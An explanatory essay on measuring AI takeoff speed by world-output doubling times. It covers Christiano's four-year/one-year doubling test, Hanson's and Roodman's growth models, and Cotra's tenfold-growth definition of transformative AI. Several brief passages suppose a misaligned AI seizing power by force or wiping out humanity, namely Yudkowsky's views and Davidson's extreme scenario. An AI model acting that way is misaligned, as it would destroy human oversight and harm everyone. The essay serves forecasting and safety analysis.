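# World-output doubling times as a measure of AI takeoff speed

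## World output, doubling times and AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that matters little in the world to AI that matters overwhelmingly. Forecasters disagree about how long it will take, and some frame the question as how quickly world output will double. A doubling now takes a little over twenty years. Two definitions in this debate use only world output. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls takeoff slow if output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, defines transformative AI by a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

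### What world output measures

World output, or gross world product (GWP), is the total value of the final goods and services the world produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting. For example, a loaf of bread counts but the flour in it does not, because the price of the loaf already includes the flour. In practice, world output is the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP). The prices and exchange rates chosen for that sum both affect how fast the world seems to grow.

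Nominal output values each year's production at that year's prices, so it rises with inflation even if production doesn't. Real output removes the effect of price changes. The April 2026 edition of the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* put nominal world output at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and projected $126.3 trillion for 2026, a rise of 6.9%. It projected real growth of only 2.6% for 2026, also at market exchange rates. The difference comes from inflation and changes in exchange rates against the dollar. Output would double in about ten years at 6.9% annual growth and in about 27 years at 2.6%. High enough inflation could double nominal output within a year without any increase in production, so a growth-based definition of takeoff only makes sense for real output.

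Adding up world output requires converting each country's output into dollars. Market exchange rates are the rates at which currencies actually trade. Purchasing-power-parity (PPP) rates are the rates at which a given sum would buy the same basket of goods in each country. PPP corrects for price differences between countries, such as a haircut costing far less in Delhi than in Zurich at market rates. The IMF's total for world output in 2025 is $118 trillion at market rates and $210 trillion at PPP.

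The choice between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP) also affects the growth rate, because it changes the weight each country gets. *Purchasing Power Parity*, Callen's explainer for the IMF's magazine, notes that the World Bank uses market rates while the IMF and the OECD use PPP. Callen points out that the choice greatly affects world growth, because China and India get much more weight under PPP, but barely affects growth in the advanced economies. In the IMF's April tables, world growth for 2025, 2026 and 2027 is 3.4%, 3.1% and 3.2% with PPP weights, and 2.9%, 2.6% and 2.6% with market weights. Growth in the advanced economies is the same with either set of weights.

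Half a percentage point would hardly matter in the middle of an AI takeoff, but the weights still might. A boom confined to rich countries would show up more strongly at market exchange rates, where those countries make up more of the total. A forecaster betting on a doubling should therefore name the series in advance. The IMF's October 2026 edition has a table for each.

### From growth rates to doubling times

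Suppose output grows at a steady yearly rate g. After T years it is (1+g)^T times its starting size. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms of both sides gives T × ln(1+g) = ln 2, and so

T = ln 2 / ln(1+g).

Running the formula backwards, the growth rate that goes with a doubling time of T years is g = 2^(1/T) − 1.

| Doubling time | Steady growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| 1 year | 100% |
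| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 2.6 years | 30% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 15 years | 4.7% |
| about 23 years | 3.1% |

The table includes a 30% row because economists who write about AI commonly call growth at or above that rate explosive. Since growth compounds, output doubles in four years at 18.9% a year, not 25%. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a good estimate of the doubling time at low growth rates but a poor one at high rates. At 100% growth, it gives about eight months instead of one year.

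Output has doubled over four years if it ends at twice its starting level, even if growth varies from year to year, as it does in real economies. For example, growth of 10%, 15%, 20% and 32% in successive years would double output, although only the last two rates exceed the steady rate in the table.

In October 2026 the IMF forecast that the world economy would grow in real terms by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after growing by 3.5% in 2025 (Fortune, *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns*, 2026). These rates correspond to doubling times of about 23, 21 and 20 years. Together the three years add roughly 10% to world output, whereas three years at the pace of a four-year doubling would add 68%.

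AI already has a small effect on these numbers. The IMF raised its 2026 growth forecast from 3.0% to 3.1% largely because of investment in AI infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). The IMF also ran a scenario with faster adoption and accelerated investment, in which world GDP is a further 0.6% higher by 2029. At current rates the world economy grows by that much in about ten weeks. The scenario describes a strong three-year investment cycle, so it is poor evidence of what much more capable AI would do, but it does show how far official forecasts are from the upper rows of the table.

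### Has growth ever changed speed this much?

For most of history, output grew much more slowly than 3% a year. It took centuries to double before the Industrial Revolution, and far longer before farming. To try to quantify these accelerations, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, treated the past as a series of "growth modes", each with its own fixed doubling time, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998).

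Nobody kept accounts of world output in prehistory, so the economic historian Brad DeLong estimated it from population, assuming that people living close to subsistence each produce a roughly constant amount. Hanson used DeLong's series but replaced its oldest entries with newer population estimates, including genetic evidence for about ten thousand people two million years ago. He fitted two models to the resulting 54 data points. One adds four exponential curves together, and the other joins three curves with a formula that lets each transition be sharp or gradual.

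| Growth mode | Doubling time, four curves added | Doubling time, three curves joined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| (no clear interpretation) | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Both models fit the series closely, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. Hanson prefers the three-mode model. In it, farming displaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for land and labor, while the change from farming to industry was slow because the two helped each other grow. Each new mode in this model grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before it. If another transition brought a similar jump, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The final version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), is more cautious. In the abstract, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly"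 suggests a new mode within a century, with a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later popular account in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson rounds the three doubling times to 250,000 years, 900 years and 15 years, and says growth sped up 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Hanson concludes that the next mode would double output in a week to a month. The rounded figures don't quite support that range, since 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is three months. The shorter range comes only from the preferred model's doubling time of 6.3 years.

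World growth has fallen short of what the 6.3-year figure implied. Hanson put the actual doubling time in 2000 at roughly 15 years and explained the gap by a transition still under way, with the industrial mode due to overtake the old one in 2020. At that crossover, the joining formula makes total growth the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.7% a year. The IMF's figure for 2025 is 3.5%. If one uses today's doubling time of twenty-odd years instead, the jump from farming to industry shrinks to about 45-fold, and another jump about as large as either past one would bring the doubling time down to between one and six months, which is much longer than two weeks but still well under a year.

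Two transitions are a very small sample, and Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data for the forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor". The model's dates look especially unreliable. When Hanson refitted the three-mode model using only data up to 1900, the industrial doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years, but the crossover moved from 2020 to about 2060. The refitted model also predicted a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, but the actual rise was 37-fold.

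History may not have come in distinct growth modes. The main alternative is continuous acceleration, in which a larger economy supports more people and more ideas, and so grows faster. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, takes this approach. Taken literally, such curves reach infinity on a particular date. A 1960 paper in *Science* put that date at November 13, 2026 for human population, and the hyperbola that best fitted Hanson's output data reached infinity in 2004. Both dates have passed, and Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* acknowledges that the growth rate has been roughly constant since 1900.

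Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, thinks the dispute changes less than one might expect. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he grants that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, but argues that a future explosion of growth is plausible on either picture. This seems right. The record shows that the doubling time of world output can fall by a large factor and that a century of steady growth does not rule out another fall, but it does not show whether AI will cause one, or when.

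### Takeoff and the search for a yardstick

The research group AI Impacts describes takeoff as AI going from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". It credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with the usual scale, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The speed of takeoff is separate from its date, so a fast takeoff could begin fifty years from now.

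Takeoff speed matters because it determines how much people can learn before the most powerful AI systems exist. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems spread through the economy for years beforehand. Accidents happen while they are still small enough to recover from, safety researchers can test their methods on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and legislators have something concrete to regulate. In a fast takeoff, people have to rely on the precautions that exist at the start. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the disagreement is about the period before powerful AI arrives. He expects weaker AI to have radically transformed the world by then, and thinks proponents of fast takeoff doubt this.

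It is hard to say when takeoff has happened. "Overwhelming influence" has no agreed threshold, and AI Impacts says the criteria are generally ambiguous, so two people could live through the same decade and disagree about whether it was a takeoff. World output is easier to agree on. The IMF and other public bodies publish the figures, so neither party to a bet controls them. The figures are numerical and go back far enough to show what growth is normal. They also cover many effects at once, so nobody has to guess in advance whether AI will matter most in medicine, freight or chip-making.

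An ordinary good invention is also very unlikely to make world output double in four years. IEEE Spectrum's article observes that no single technology had much visible effect on world growth between 1950 and 2003, despite all the technical change of those decades. Hanson suggests that a machine substitute for human labor could have a large enough effect, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

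By 2020, measuring AI takeoff by world output had become common. Kokotajlo (2020) objected to the practice in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, but described the tenfold-acceleration definition of transformative AI as apparently standard. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy instead measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This measure is closer to what AI can do, but no statistical office publishes it.

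In a published exchange with Christiano, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's description of fast takeoff as growth jumping from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone, so output data would never show a year of 3,000% growth. Even without a catastrophe, real GDP may leave out much of what AI produces.

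## A four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling

Christiano proposed the doubling test in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it does, and he called a future in which this happens "slow takeoff." He also predicted an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, "etc." So in general, for any number of years n, output should double in 4n years before it doubles in n years.

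### Why output, and why a factor of four

Christiano uses output because he considers much faster growth one of the simplest consequences of incredibly powerful AI and a good barometer of the others, including large military advantages. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses GDP for a similar reason, because it correlates with military power, technological progress and the total productive capacity of civilization. Davidson also expects growth to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI or a few other possible breakthroughs, such as radical biotechnology, so if growth accelerates sharply and nothing else explains it, AI is probably the main cause.

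The test quantifies Christiano's expectation that very powerful AI, which could produce growth of perhaps 50% a year, will arrive before incredibly powerful AI. He thinks the gap will probably last years, not months or decades. Two years of 50% growth multiply output by 2.25, which passes the test even if the economy did not grow at all before that. If the gap lasts only six months, the same growth rate adds 22%, and growth over the preceding three and a half years has to average about 15% a year for output to double in four years. The test therefore distinguishes fairly well between a gap of years and a gap of months.

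The choice of four years has less justification. Christiano later said he meant the threshold to be faster than historical precedent and had probably looked at long-run estimates of world output when choosing it, but he didn't remember exactly how he settled on four.

### Where the line falls

The four-year interval must be "complete", meaning that it ends before the one-year interval begins. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) uses the same interpretation. If the intervals could overlap, almost every takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles also ends a four-year interval in which output at least doubles, unless output fell over the previous three years.

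Here are two growth paths that end in the same one-year doubling:

| | Path A | Path B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in year 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Growth in year 2 | 10% | 12% |
| Growth in year 3 | 20% | 25% |
| Growth in year 4 | 35% | 45% |
| Output after four years, as a multiple of the start | 1.87 | 2.13 |
| Growth in year 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Takeoff | fast | slow |

The two paths would feel much the same to anyone living through them. Path A counts as "fast" even though growth is already explosive in the fourth year, before the one-year doubling. It would have counted as "slow" if growth that year had been 45% instead of 35%. A looser reading of "complete" would also make it slow, because a little over five weeks into year 5, output is twice what it was four years earlier. Since the two paths differ so little, it seems better to report the multiple itself (1.87 or 2.13) along with "fast"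 or "slow".

A large jump can also count as slow. Suppose growth leaps overnight from 3% to 26% a year, stays there for three years, and then leaps to 100%. Output doubles during the three years at 26%, so the four-year doubling comes first and the takeoff counts as slow, even though the jump from 3% to 26% is enormous. The general version of the test, which Christiano indicates with "etc.", does catch this jump, because no twelve-year doubling came before the three-year doubling. Anyone who quotes only the headline version is testing only the last step of the acceleration.

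The wording doesn't require the growth to come from new technology either. If a war or pandemic halved world output and it recovered within four years, output would have doubled without any contribution from AI. The doubling test needs the exclusion that Davidson applies to a related measure, the time it takes growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year. Davidson excludes growth from recovery after a disaster or war, and wants frontier technological progress to be the main driver.

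### When no one-year doubling comes

If output doubles in four years and growth then levels off, so that output never doubles in one year, the takeoff is most naturally read as slow, because a four-year doubling happened and no one-year doubling preceded it. A world in which neither doubling ever happens is harder to classify. If every takeoff that isn't slow counts as fast, then a century of 3% growth would absurdly be a fast takeoff.

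The test should be treated as conditional on an AI revolution happening. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that if the talk of such a revolution is right at all, GDP will grow extremely fast at some point, and the question is whether it passes through an intermediate phase first. If there is no revolution, there is no takeoff to classify. Christiano gives some probability to futures of this kind, including one where a single dominant power stops economic growth before output ever doubles in four years. Anyone who turns the test into a forecasting question has to decide how to resolve it in these cases when the deadline arrives. The forecasting site Metaculus has had the question open since 2018, with resolution due in 2050 (Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018)).

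In a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky said he would happily argue that no four-year doubling will come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming and transforming the solar system over a few days counts as that one-year doubling. He called the point "massively overdetermined".

In Yudkowsky's scenario, no people are left to buy final goods and services, and no statistical office is left to add them up, so it is unclear whether the AIs' output counts as world output. Astral Codex Ten is willing to count GDP "as measured by AIs, after humans have been wiped out", and on that reading Yudkowsky is predicting a fast takeoff. If output has to be for people, he is predicting that neither doubling will occur, and the test can't classify his scenario. The first reading is more useful for comparing views, because it captures a real disagreement between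 Yudkowsky and Christiano. It doesn't work for a bet, because no one would be alive to collect if Yudkowsky won.

### Hyperbolic growth and the exponent B

The test has a simple answer if growth depends only on the size of the economy. Suppose world output y grows at a rate of s × y^B, where s is a constant and the exponent B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays constant. Growth is hyperbolic if B is positive, meaning that the growth rate rises as the economy grows.

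Output then increases by s × y^(1+B) per year. The time it takes to go from y to 2y is the integral of 1/(s × u^(1+B)) as u runs from y to 2y, which comes to

T(y) = (1 − 2^(−B)) / (s × B × y^B).

To get the next doubling time, put 2y in place of y. The denominator grows by a factor of 2^B and nothing else changes, so

T(2y) = 2^(−B) × T(y).

Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, so the doubling just before the first one-year doubling takes 2^B years. Because doublings steadily get shorter, it is the shortest one completed by then. Takeoff is therefore slow if 2^B is at most 4, which means that B is at most 2. This condition doesn't depend on the constant s, so the date of the takeoff makes no difference. It depends only on the ratio of four years to one, so the eight-and-two version always gives the same result on this kind of path.

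Christiano's own picture of the future in *Hyperbolic growth* (2017) was well inside the slow region, with successive doublings taking 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and then half a year. The doubling time roughly halves at each step, which corresponds to B = 1. He had little idea whether the sequence would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) estimates B from the historical record. It treats world output since prehistory as one run of a random process, in which growth depends on the size of the economy but random shocks, such as a plague or a lucky invention, can change the path of all later output. Roodman then finds the parameters that make the observed history most likely. The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. It uses data from 10,000 BC onward, to avoid assuming that growth worked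 the same way before language, and only one observation per decade after 1950, because the fluctuations in annual data may bias B downward.

Other samples give values of B from 0.43 to 0.63. To test whether errors in the ancient figures could explain the result, Roodman scaled the series down and then up, changing the oldest numbers most, and got values of 0.49 and 0.62. For output per person, which barely changed for millennia and then rose sharply, B is much higher, at 1.70 (standard error 0.34). The economist Michael Kremer had earlier estimated a value of 1.03 for world population.

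The next table converts these exponents into the ratio between successive doubling times. It also shows how long growth would take to rise from 5% to 20% a year, which is about 15/B years on a hyperbolic path.

| B | Each doubling time divided by the next | Years from 5% to 20% growth | Takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 (Roodman, world output) | 1.5 | 27 | slow |
| 1 (Christiano's sketch, roughly) | 2 | 15 | slow |
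| 1.7 (Roodman, output per person) | 3.2 | 9 | slow |
| 2 | 4 | 7.5 | slow, just |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | fast |

A fast takeoff would require world output to grow with an exponent B of 2, more than three times Roodman's preferred value of 0.55. The gap of almost thirty standard errors overstates how much is known, because a standard error only measures uncertainty about B if the model is right, and Roodman's own checks show that the model misses important things.

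One check in Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fits the model only to data before a given date and compares its predictions with what happened next. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions each time, but since 1990 it has been low relative to them. The preferred fit gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. On a smooth curve with that date and B = 0.55, the world economy would have been growing at more than 6% a year in 2019, about twice the actual rate. So growth can speed up much faster than the long-run exponent suggests, as it did in the nineteenth century, and it can also stop speeding up for decades.

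Some researchers doubt that history supports hyperbolic growth. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* finds that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth with more recent data for a key parameter, and argues that it probably overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times. This objection matters for whether to expect an acceleration, but less for the doubling test, because it pushes B toward zero, further from 2.

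The bigger problem is that B describes economies in which people did the inventing. If AI takes over that work, the relation between the size of the economy and its growth rate could change, and we can't estimate by how much from 12,000 years of past data. Another approach replaces the hyperbolic curve with a model that treats AI output as a separate, growing part of the economy. In the simplest version of that model, according to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, whether the four-year doubling comes first depends on how fast AI output grows, with the threshold at threefold a year.

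### Has a fast takeoff happened before?

AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in n years without having first doubled in 4n years. It used a long series of output estimates from Wikipedia, mostly drawn from DeLong's dataset. For each date, it calculated how long the latest doubling had taken, then checked whether any doubling that ended before that one began had taken at most four times as long.

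AI Impacts found two apparent cases. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, it doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. AI Impacts is less sure of this older case because there are so few data points before 10,000 BC. Near the end of the period before 10,000 BC, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and doubling required growth of $1.8 billion. At that pace, doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, so an earlier doubling within 24,000 years seems unlikely. The older case coincides with the beginning of farming, around 9000 BC.

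The late Middle Ages also came close to qualifying. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, and it hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. But it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so the period doesn't qualify. Output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, and part of the later growth was presumably recovery.

The data behind the two ancient cases are very uncertain. The uncertainty range that Roodman borrows from a climate-modeling database is plus or minus 100% for population in 10,000 BC, and still 75% in 1 AD. An error of 100% is as large as the doubling AI Impacts was trying to date. The income figures are no more reliable. DeLong extended them backward using the link between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and Roodman doubts that this link held when most people lived near subsistence. DeLong's method also does poorly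 where it can be compared with later estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. It shows income per person rising substantially between 1 and 1000 AD, while Maddison's estimates show it falling slightly.

The record for the last thousand years is better, and it shows no fast takeoff. Davidson calculated successive doubling times from Roodman's data. The doubling that ended in 1100 took 1,055 years, and the next four took 539, 223, 83 and 33. Each of those four was between two and three times as fast as the one before, and the largest ratio was 2.7, for the doubling that ended in 1870. None of the five doublings since 1913 was at least twice as fast as its predecessor. The largest ratio in Christiano's list in *Hyperbolic growth*, which uses a version of DeLong's series, is 3. The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by either set of figures.

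Of the two great accelerations in the history of output, then, one was slow and the other may have been fast. Christiano originally thought that a fast takeoff would break any plausible historical precedent, but he said this was wrong after hearing of the AI Impacts result. He is somewhat skeptical of the ancient numbers and suspects that revisions will make the early accelerations look milder, but he accepts that a factor of four still won't look that crazy. This seems about right. The farming acceleration is too poorly measured to show that fast takeoffs happen, but since it may have been one, we can't say that they never do.

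Davidson turns the same ratios into a graded scale for the future. He calls a takeoff fast if one doubling time is at least four times the next, and slow if it is at most twice the next. (Under Christiano's wording, a ratio of exactly four is slow, but the difference is minor.) His best guess is that a couple of the coming ratios will be 3 or 4 before the ratios settle slightly below 2. He puts the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%, but also finds it plausible that every ratio will be below 2. Unlike a yes-or-no test, the scale lets a forecaster say where in the sequence the jump will come and how big it will be.

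### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

The doubling test measures AI's effect on the economy, not how fast AI itself improves. Davidson defines capability takeoff as how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world, such as adding about $5 trillion a year to global GDP, to transforming it on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

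Fast capability takeoff makes fast impact takeoff more likely, but Davidson describes how either can be faster than the other. Laboratories might go from mediocre systems to superhuman ones within months, while regulation, safety concerns and other bottlenecks keep those systems out of most of the economy. If these obstacles ease over several decades, impact takeoff is slow. Alternatively, more advanced AI might be quicker to adopt than its predecessors, perhaps because its users have to adjust less. The economic effects of several generations of AI then arrive close together, and impact takeoff is faster than capability takeoff. In the extreme case, regulation prevents nearly all economic impact until a misaligned AI suddenly takes power by force.

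Even without regulation, physical bottlenecks can keep output from growing in step with AI ability. Building a house takes materials, which more thinking can't replace. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labor raises GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. Fourfold is two doublings, so a burst of new AI labor could still produce a one-year doubling. After that, growth would depend on how fast people and machines could build factories and improve technology, and further gains in AI ability might barely raise output for a while.

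Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capabilities takeoff, but harder to forecast because it depends on more things. His framework is most reliable for capabilities, and his impact figures leave out various possible delays. This is a drawback of the doubling test. Two people can agree completely about how AI will improve and still disagree about the outcome of the test, because one expects hospitals, building firms and governments to adopt AI much faster than the other does.

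The terms also conflict with Bostrom's older scale, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or more. Path B in the table above goes from 5% growth to 100% growth in five years. That is slow on Christiano's test and moderate on Bostrom's scale, but most people who lived through it would probably find it terrifyingly fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but not something one would want to ski down. Davidson forecasts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs to being able to do all of them, and people had been calling scenarios like that "slow takeoff".

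### Does a slow takeoff come sooner?

The LessWrong writer Raemon objects to the term "slow takeoff" in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon worries that people will predictably hear it as a claim that powerful AI is a long way off, and will make real decisions on that basis. Raemon suggests "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. These aren't perfect substitutes, since a smooth takeoff can also be short. Steady scaling might take AI from its first transformative uses to far beyond human ability within a year. For the doubling test, "gradual" and "abrupt" growth would probably mislead the fewest people, but "slow" and "fast" are already established.

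Christiano argued that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner, because weaker systems change the economy before superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today. The effects come earlier only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, and the two sides don't share that date. In Yudkowsky's version of the graph, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, but it peaks later.

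Christiano and Davidson are both right, but about different comparisons. If two forecasters agree on when superintelligence will arrive, the one who expects a slower takeoff must expect more disruption before then, as Christiano says. Davidson instead compares forecasters who agree on how much computation and research it takes to train an AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. In that case, a faster takeoff means a longer wait for that AI, because the systems before it do less to speed up AI development. A slower takeoff brings both the early effects and the powerful AI sooner. If forecasters agree on neither, as Yudkowsky and Christiano do not, their dates can't be inferred from the doubling test alone. A forecaster who expects a four-year doubling to come first could think it will begin in 2030 or in 2075.

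## Transformative AI defined by a tenfold acceleration of growth

The doubling test classifies a takeoff by its speed but doesn't predict when it will happen. Forecasters who want a date usually ask when "transformative AI" will arrive, a term Cotra defined in terms of world output. Her definition is a more precise version of Karnofsky's, which didn't mention growth rates.

### From the Industrial Revolution to a growth rate

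In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was about to make risks from advanced AI a major priority. It needed a term for AI with enormous effects, whether or not that AI resembled a human mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offers two definitions. Roughly, transformative AI sets off a transition that is "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. In more detail, it is AI that fits at least one of three descriptions:

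- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

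Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thinks that anything fitting the detailed one would quite likely fit the rough one. The first two descriptions, like Cotra's version, are about what AI could do, and only the third requires AI to have changed the world.

Most readers thought the rough definition meant a much smaller change than Karnofsky intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser partly blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution is far larger than any other on the charts, including those from the Black Death and both world wars.

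*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) defines transformative AI as software that "causes a tenfold acceleration" in world economic growth, assuming that people use it wherever that would be profitable. The definition is based on an earlier tenfold acceleration, from growth in world output of about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. The world economy was growing at 2 to 3% a year, so the threshold is 20 to 30%. Four years of growth at 20% multiply output by 2.07, and four years at 30% by 2.86. So if people use transformative AI that widely, the world economy more than doubles within four years of its arrival.

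In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview by Filan (2021), Cotra gave the same threshold as a doubling time of two and a half years instead of 25. Because of compounding, doubling output in two and a half years takes growth of 32% a year, slightly more than ten times the 2.8% a year that doubles it in 25.

This is a very high bar. Cotra notes that most economists consider even 6% growth implausible this century. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, calculates that ten years of 20% growth would bring as much technological progress as about 90 years at the twentieth-century pace of 2%. Clancy points out that 90 years was enough to go from covered wagons to rockets.

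### Why tenfold?

The factor of ten depends on when one takes the Industrial Revolution to have ended, because growth kept rising after 1850. Davidson's growth report for Coefficient Giving describes two tenfold steps, from 0.03% to 0.3% over thousands of years and from 0.3% to 3% over a few hundred. From Cotra's starting point of 0.1% to today's 3%, growth sped up thirtyfold. Another thirtyfold acceleration would mean growth of 60 to 90% a year, close to a one-year doubling. A tenfold acceleration is therefore a fairly cautious reading of "comparable to the Industrial Revolution", even though the resulting growth rate sounds extreme.

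A threshold defined as a multiple of ordinary growth also changes with the growth rate used as the baseline. The IMF's forecast for 2026 gives a threshold of 31% with PPP weights and 26% at market exchange rates. If ordinary growth slowed to 1% by the middle of the century, a tenfold acceleration would bring it to only 10%, with a doubling time of about seven years. Coefficient Giving considers that kind of stagnation highly plausible. A fixed threshold of 20 or 30% is therefore better than a ratio for forecasting transformative AI decades ahead.

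The definition is also harder to apply if AI improves gradually. Suppose that successive generations of AI raise growth from 3% to 6%, then 12%, then 24% and finally 30%. No generation more than doubles the growth rate, so one could argue that no single system is transformative. Cotra avoids this problem partly by allowing a collection of programs to count. She also told Filan that she has in mind a model that would double the economy "within a couple of years" if someone dropped it into the world as it was then, which hadn't already adapted to the model's predecessors. By that standard, the model behind the 24% growth probably qualifies, although it only doubled an already fast rate.

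### The deployment clause

The definition includes a deployment clause, which assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable. The definition therefore concerns potential output and how fast it would grow with the software in wide use. Actual growth can be far lower.

If a laboratory trained a model that could do almost all office work cheaply, but kept it on its own servers because it didn't trust the model, world output might still grow by only 3% that year and the next. Transformative AI would have arrived under Cotra's definition, but statistical offices would not record a faster doubling of output unless the laboratory released the model. The same would be true if governments banned it. Laboratories do use models before anyone else can. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access to the company's Claude Mythos Preview model separately from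 its release. Nothing suggests that this model met Cotra's threshold, but a model can exist for some time before it affects the economy.

The word "profitable" also limits what counts. A system that could do every job in the world for ten times the human wage would not qualify, because hardly anyone would gain by using it. This matches Karnofsky's condition that AI do the work for about what people cost. But profit depends on law as well as technology. A banned model still counts, because it would be profitable if it were allowed. Heavy insurance requirements or a tax on automated work would reduce the profit itself, and then it's unclear whether the clause means profitable under those rules or profitable without them. The second reading seems closer to the purpose, since under the first a tax could stop a system from counting as transformative without changing what it can do.

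Open Philanthropy had earlier made a related distinction between impact that has happened and impact that is "locked in". It suggested that by 1810 the eventual effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been essentially guaranteed, though most were still to come. Cotra's clause is weaker, because locked-in growth will eventually show up in output figures, while a permanently banned model could meet her definition without ever raising output.

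People often drop the clause about widespread use when they repeat the definition, as Cotra did when she summarized it for Filan. Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving describes her as using the term for AI that drives world output to grow by about 20 to 30% a year, and gives her estimates as roughly 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Cotra estimates when it will become affordable to train a single model that would be transformative if many copies of it were in use everywhere. That could happen years before growth accelerates, but without the clause her estimates read as probabilities of the acceleration itself.

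### Do the models of 2026 already qualify?

No one seems to have argued that current AI systems meet Cotra's threshold of a tenfold acceleration of growth. They easily count as transformative in looser senses of the word, since some writers call AI transformative because of effects it already has, as CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* points out.

The growth figures don't show an acceleration. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators, largely from US data, and compares each with the range its past behavior would predict. On July 1, 2026, the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Growth in output, labor productivity and total factor productivity was within the normal range. Two indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, counted as strong evidence, but both were continuing long upward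 trends.

These figures can't settle the question, because the deployment clause leaves open the possibility that the 2026 models would produce 20% growth if businesses used them fully. Assessing that requires looking at places where people already use the models heavily. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with the company's own AI writing much of it. That is a large change in one kind of work, but engineers there still direct and review the AI, and lines of code are a poor measure of what software is worth.

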